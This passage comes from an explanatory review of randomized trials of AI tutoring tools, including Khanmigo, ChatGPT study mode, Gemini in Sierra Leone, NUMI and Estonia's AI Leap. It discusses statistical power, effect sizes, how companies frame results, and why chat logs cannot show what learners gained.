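The smaller effect is also much harder to detect. A common rule of thumb is that each group needs about 16/d² learners, where d is the effect in standard deviations. That gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level.

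| Effect the trial has to detect | Calculation | Learners per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 SD, if everyone uses the tutor | 16 / 0.30² | About 180 |
| 0.12 SD, if 40% use it | 16 / 0.12² | About 1,100 |

A company that planned its trial around the 0.30 SD effect and recruited 180 learners per group would have only about a one in five chance of detecting the 0.12 SD effect, so it couldn't conclude from finding nothing that the tutor doesn't work. A single school with 100 pupils in each group can reliably detect only an effect of about 0.40 SD or more, which is larger than most of the trials below found.

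A trial that assigns whole classes needs even more learners, because pupils in one class share a teacher and tend to do well or badly together. The number of learners needed is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the class size and ρ is the share of the variation in scores that lies between classes. With 25 pupils in a class and a ρ of 0.1, the factor is 3.4, so 1,100 learners per group become about 3,700, or 150 classes. Researchers can reduce this number considerably by adjusting for pupils' earlier scores.

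Researchers can also estimate the effect on users by dividing the average effect by the share of people who used the tutor, here 0.12 by 0.4. This is valid if the offer did nothing for the people who ignored it, but it doesn't make the evidence any stronger. In the second year of the Khanmigo trial, pupils in the grades assigned to the program gained an average of 0.08 SD, and about 61% of them were still in the remedial sessions. Dividing the gain by that share gives roughly 0.14 SD for a full year of participation. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan calls 0.14 "the number I want to anchor on".

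The 0.14 figure is useful to a parent whose child will attend all year, but 0.08 is the better guide for a school district deciding what to buy. Pupils counted as participating if their school had scheduled them for the sessions, even if they never wrote to Khanmigo, so 0.14 is not the effect of talking to it.

Use can be far lower than 40%. LA School Report describes a Stanford study of another AI tutoring program, in which students were supposed to complete two 30-minute sessions but averaged about two minutes a week in one district and five in another.

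### Trials of study mode and Guided Learning

*New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (OpenAI, 2026) reports a test of study mode with more than 300 college students preparing for exams in neuroscience and microeconomics. One group studied with Google Search, YouTube and similar resources, with AI summaries switched off. The other two groups used slightly different versions of study mode, in sessions of nominally 40 minutes. In microeconomics, students with study mode scored about 15% higher than the group without AI. In neuroscience they scored slightly higher, but the difference could easily be due to chance, and technical problems had shortened some students' study time.

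The 15% is relative to the other group's score, so an average of 60 marks would become 69. OpenAI reported the results for everyone offered study mode, including students who barely used it. However, the trial had no group with ordinary ChatGPT, so it can't show that the guidance helped. The Middlebury students, who had no guided mode, also beat a group without AI.

The lack of an effect in neuroscience doesn't tell us much either, because if the three groups were the same size, the trial could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.35 SD or more between study mode and no AI. OpenAI was still analysing the data when it published these figures in March 2026, and acknowledged that what matters is whether the gains last. Walker and colleagues describe one other trial of study mode, by Kao and colleagues (2025), in which 90 Taiwanese tenth-graders did better at argumentation and critical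 thinking than classmates who got feedback from each other or no extra help.

Google's trial of Guided Learning in Sierra Leone has a stronger design. *Teaching with Gemini* analyses 1,423 pupils, in 48 classes at 12 schools, who took maths tests before and after the eight-week program. All the teachers had the same training before anyone knew which classes would use Gemini. An outside company, Oxford MeasurEd, wrote the tests and scored them without knowing which pupils had used Gemini. Only half the questions covered that term's topics, so pupils' scores didn't depend only on having practised the right exercises.

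The average gain of 0.258 SD would move a pupil from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. The confidence interval is wide because the researchers assigned whole classes, which makes the estimate only about as precise as one from a trial that assigned 290 pupils individually.

Pupils with higher starting scores gained more, with the estimated gain rising by 0.195 SD for each additional SD in starting score. A pupil who started one SD above average would gain about 0.45 SD, compared with about 0.06 SD for one who started one SD below. The report suggests that weak reading, low motivation and unfamiliarity with computers may have held some pupils back. A school that buys such a tutor mainly for pupils who are behind will probably see a smaller gain than the average.

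The report also estimates a gain of 0.38 SD from completing the 12 hours of use that Google had asked for, which 69% of pupils did. This estimate is too high because it is calculated as if pupils who fell short of 12 hours gained nothing. The report separately estimates that each hour of use added 0.016 SD, or about 0.19 SD over 12 hours.

Google DeepMind (2026) presents the average gain as roughly 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical learning progress. This holds only if a typical year's progress is 0.15 to 0.22 standard deviations, which reflects how slowly many pupils in poorer countries advance. In a country where pupils usually learn more in a year, the same gain would equal fewer months of progress.

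Nobody knows yet whether the gain lasted. The last lessons with Gemini were on 5 December 2025, and the AEA RCT Registry, where economists register trials in advance, lists data collection as ending on 10 December.

### What an AI tutor adds to maths software

Oreopoulos and colleagues used a harder test, comparing the AI tutor with the same software without AI. Pupils in 20 Tennessee schools spent one lesson on a program called NUMI, which had videos, exercises and instant marking. After a mistake, pupils without AI saw a worked solution, while pupils with AI got a tutor that led them through the problem with questions and explanations.

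In the first exercise, among pupils who could move on freely, those with the tutor completed about one question fewer and spent 1.6 minutes longer. Among pupils who had to get three in a row right, the tutor seemed to help after mistakes. With it, their next attempt was correct 8.5 percentage points more often, though they took almost three minutes longer to reach a correct answer.

Pupils who had used the tutor did not clearly do better overall on the unassisted test a week later. The most encouraging result was among pupils who had to get three answers right in a row. On the question that matched their first exercise, 40.2% of those with the tutor were right, compared with 37.0% of those without (p = 0.065). That three-point gain isn't trivial, since the practice itself seems to have produced about as much. But it was the best of several comparisons, and one of several will often look promising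 by chance. Oreopoulos told FutureEd that there were "at least some hints that it has some positive value".

One lesson and a four-question test may have been too little to reveal a benefit. The Khanmigo trial lasted two years, and the average gain for all pupils in the assigned grades was 0.06 to 0.08 SD per school year. The comparison pupils had their usual remedial sessions, which in 14 of the 18 schools included some other maths software. Oreopoulos and Low found that the gain per hour was close to earlier estimates for Khan Academy without AI. The extra practice therefore probably produced the gain, and there is little sign that Khanmigo added to it. At about $15 per pupil a year, the package could still be worth buying.

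Contractor and Reyes describe another trial in which students were rewarded for correct answers on an unassisted exam. Compared with students who had practised without AI, those who had used a guided AI scored 0.12 SD lower and those with unrestricted access scored 0.04 SD higher. Neither difference was statistically clear. As with NUMI, students with AI attempted fewer practice questions.

### Better problems in Taipei and human tutors in England

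A tutor can also help by choosing what a learner works on next. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a five-month Python course at ten Taipei high schools. All the students had the same AI tutor, which avoided giving answers until they had made a substantial effort. Half worked through problems in a fixed order from easy to hard. For the other half, software estimated how well each student had mastered the topic, then picked the next problem from four levels of difficulty. It based the estimate partly on how many serious attempts the student had needed and on whether they used the chat to understand the idea or try to get the answer.

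In a written exam without AI, students who were given problems in a personalised order scored 0.15 SD higher. A leak test could not have predicted this, because both groups used the same tutor. Walker and colleagues note that beginners and students at lower-ranked schools benefited most, the reverse of the pattern in Sierra Leone. One possible reason is that an easier problem helps a weak student more than a better conversation about a problem that is too hard, but no trial has compared the two.

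The results cover 770 of the 1,047 students who took part. Chung and colleagues excluded students who dropped out, students flagged for cheating and some whose course differed from the standard one. They had set the main exclusion rules in advance, and similar numbers dropped out of each group, so the comparison is probably fair. But the 0.15 SD gain is for students who stayed, and a school would get a smaller gain overall if many of its students dropped out.

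The English trial of LearnLM on Eedi's maths platform covered 165 pupils in five schools. After a pupil's mistake, the platform randomly opened a chat with either a human tutor or LearnLM under human supervision. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* reports that pupils then solved 66.2% of the platform's problems on the next topic after a chat with LearnLM, compared with 60.7% after one with a human tutor alone. The trial did not measure results on a later exam. It suggests that a tutor can safely let LearnLM draft the messages, but it doesn't show how LearnLM would perform unsupervised.

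| Tool | Learners | Compared with | Result | Who ran it or paid for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT study mode | Over 300 college students | Search and YouTube, without AI | About 15% higher in microeconomics, no clear effect in neuroscience | OpenAI ran it |
| Gemini Guided Learning | 1,423 pupils in Sierra Leone | Usual lessons | +0.26 SD | Google and Fab AI, an education technology organisation, ran it with money from Google.org and the Gates Foundation |
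| NUMI's AI tutor | 6,997 US pupils | The same software without AI | No clear overall gain after a week | University researchers, who also built NUMI, with money from foundations and Canadian research councils |
| Khan Academy with Khanmigo | Pupils behind in maths at 18 US schools | Usual remedial sessions | +0.06 to 0.08 SD a year | Independent researchers, with the same funders as NUMI |
| Personalised problem order | 770 Taiwanese students | The same tutor with a fixed order | +0.15 SD | University researchers, with the Taipei city government and US government bodies as partners |
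| LearnLM with human tutors | 165 English pupils | Human tutors alone | At least as good | Google and Eedi ran it |

The largest gain in SD comes from the Sierra Leone trial, which Google, the tutor's maker, helped to run, so it calls for some caution. But that trial compared the tutor with ordinary lessons, while the Tennessee trial compared NUMI with good software. Pupils in Sierra Leone also used their tutor for about 15 hours, and pupils in Tennessee used NUMI for one lesson. These differences could explain the gap in gains, even if Google's involvement caused no bias.

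### Estonia's study of nearly 20,000 students

Estonia is running a far larger study. Its national program, AI Leap, gives upper secondary students a learning app that the education ministry, university researchers and OpenAI adapted from ChatGPT Edu, according to GovInsider's *Estonia exercises sovereignty in its ministry-led AI movement for schools*. OpenAI says nearly 20,000 students aged 16 to 18 are taking part in the research over several months.

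The researchers do not seem to have published any results on learning yet. Apolitical, a website for public servants, reported that findings were due later in 2026. Meanwhile, Eurydice, the European Union's education information network, announced in November that the program was expanding across general and vocational education.

Early figures on use suggest the study will need its large sample. By March 2026, about two months after the national launch, 7,700 students had activated accounts, and just under half of them used the app each week. If all 20,000 students could have used it, fewer than one in five did so weekly. A gain of 0.30 SD among those weekly users would be less than 0.06 SD when averaged across all 20,000, and a trial would need at least 4,400 students per group to detect it. Use may well have grown since.

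The choice of comparison group will matter too. The app is available to all students, so the researchers can't simply compare schools with and without it unless some schools started later or got a different version.

### OpenAI's measurement suite and what usage logs leave out

The Estonian study also tests the Learning Outcomes Measurement Suite, a set of tools that OpenAI developed with the University of Tartu and Stanford's SCALE Initiative. SCALE also produced the Stanford review, which its director, Susanna Loeb, co-wrote.

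The suite has five parts. System instructions set how the model teaches. Classifiers search anonymised chats for moments when someone may be learning, such as correcting a mistake. Graders assess whether the learner achieved their aim at those moments and whether the model taught well. Other graders track the same learner over time for changes in traits such as persistence. Learners also take standard tests of abilities such as memory and critical thinking before, during and after they have access, and schools can add exam scores.

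Only the tests and exam scores can directly show what a learner can do alone. OpenAI delivers the standard tests through ChatGPT, so someone would have to make sure that learners take them without help. The other parts can help explain why a tutor works or fails, but a company that used them as its main evidence would be assessing conversations rather than what learners can do.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) explains why this is a general problem. A company's usage logs record what people ask for, how they work with the assistant and what they produce. To measure learning, a researcher also needs people's unassisted ability before (K₀) and after (K₁) using the assistant, which the logs don't contain. The skill they have formed is the difference, K₁ − K₀.

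Two pupils might ask for a hint about the last two hours of the bus journey and then both type 82, one after multiplying 41 by 2 and the other after getting the number from a friend. Their logs would be the same. An engineer who already knows how to write a program and a student who will never learn to would also have the same logs if both asked for the finished code.

Collecting more conversations doesn't show whether students learned from them. Fan cites an Anthropic report on 574,740 student conversations, about 47% of which were direct requests with little further engagement. That is worrying if the students were meant to be practising, but according to the report, classifying conversations this way can't establish what anyone learned. Trials measure learning properly, but most have no more than about a thousand participants and last a few weeks.

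Some researchers have linked learners' chats to their later performance on a small scale. In the Othello study by Li and colleagues, with 111 people, players tended to do better alone afterwards if the assistant had explained the position (a correlation of +0.23) and worse if it had told them the next move (−0.24). Even the strongest correlation, +0.36 for thinking aloud, accounts for only about 13% of the variation between people, so a company that predicted individual learners' test results from their chats would often be wrong. In Sierra Leone, Google couldn't link individual pupils' chats to their results because pupils shared tablets and the researchers couldn't tell whose chat was whose.

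Fan proposes that companies randomly vary whether an assistant gives an answer, a hint, feedback or an evaluation, then, with users' consent, link their logs to tests they take later without AI. This would show which kind of help builds skill among ordinary users, not just those in a classroom trial. The hardest part may be getting people to take the test, since a learner who abandoned a chat halfway has little reason to return for an exam a month later. If mainly motivated learners come back, the company will again be measuring an unrepresentative group.
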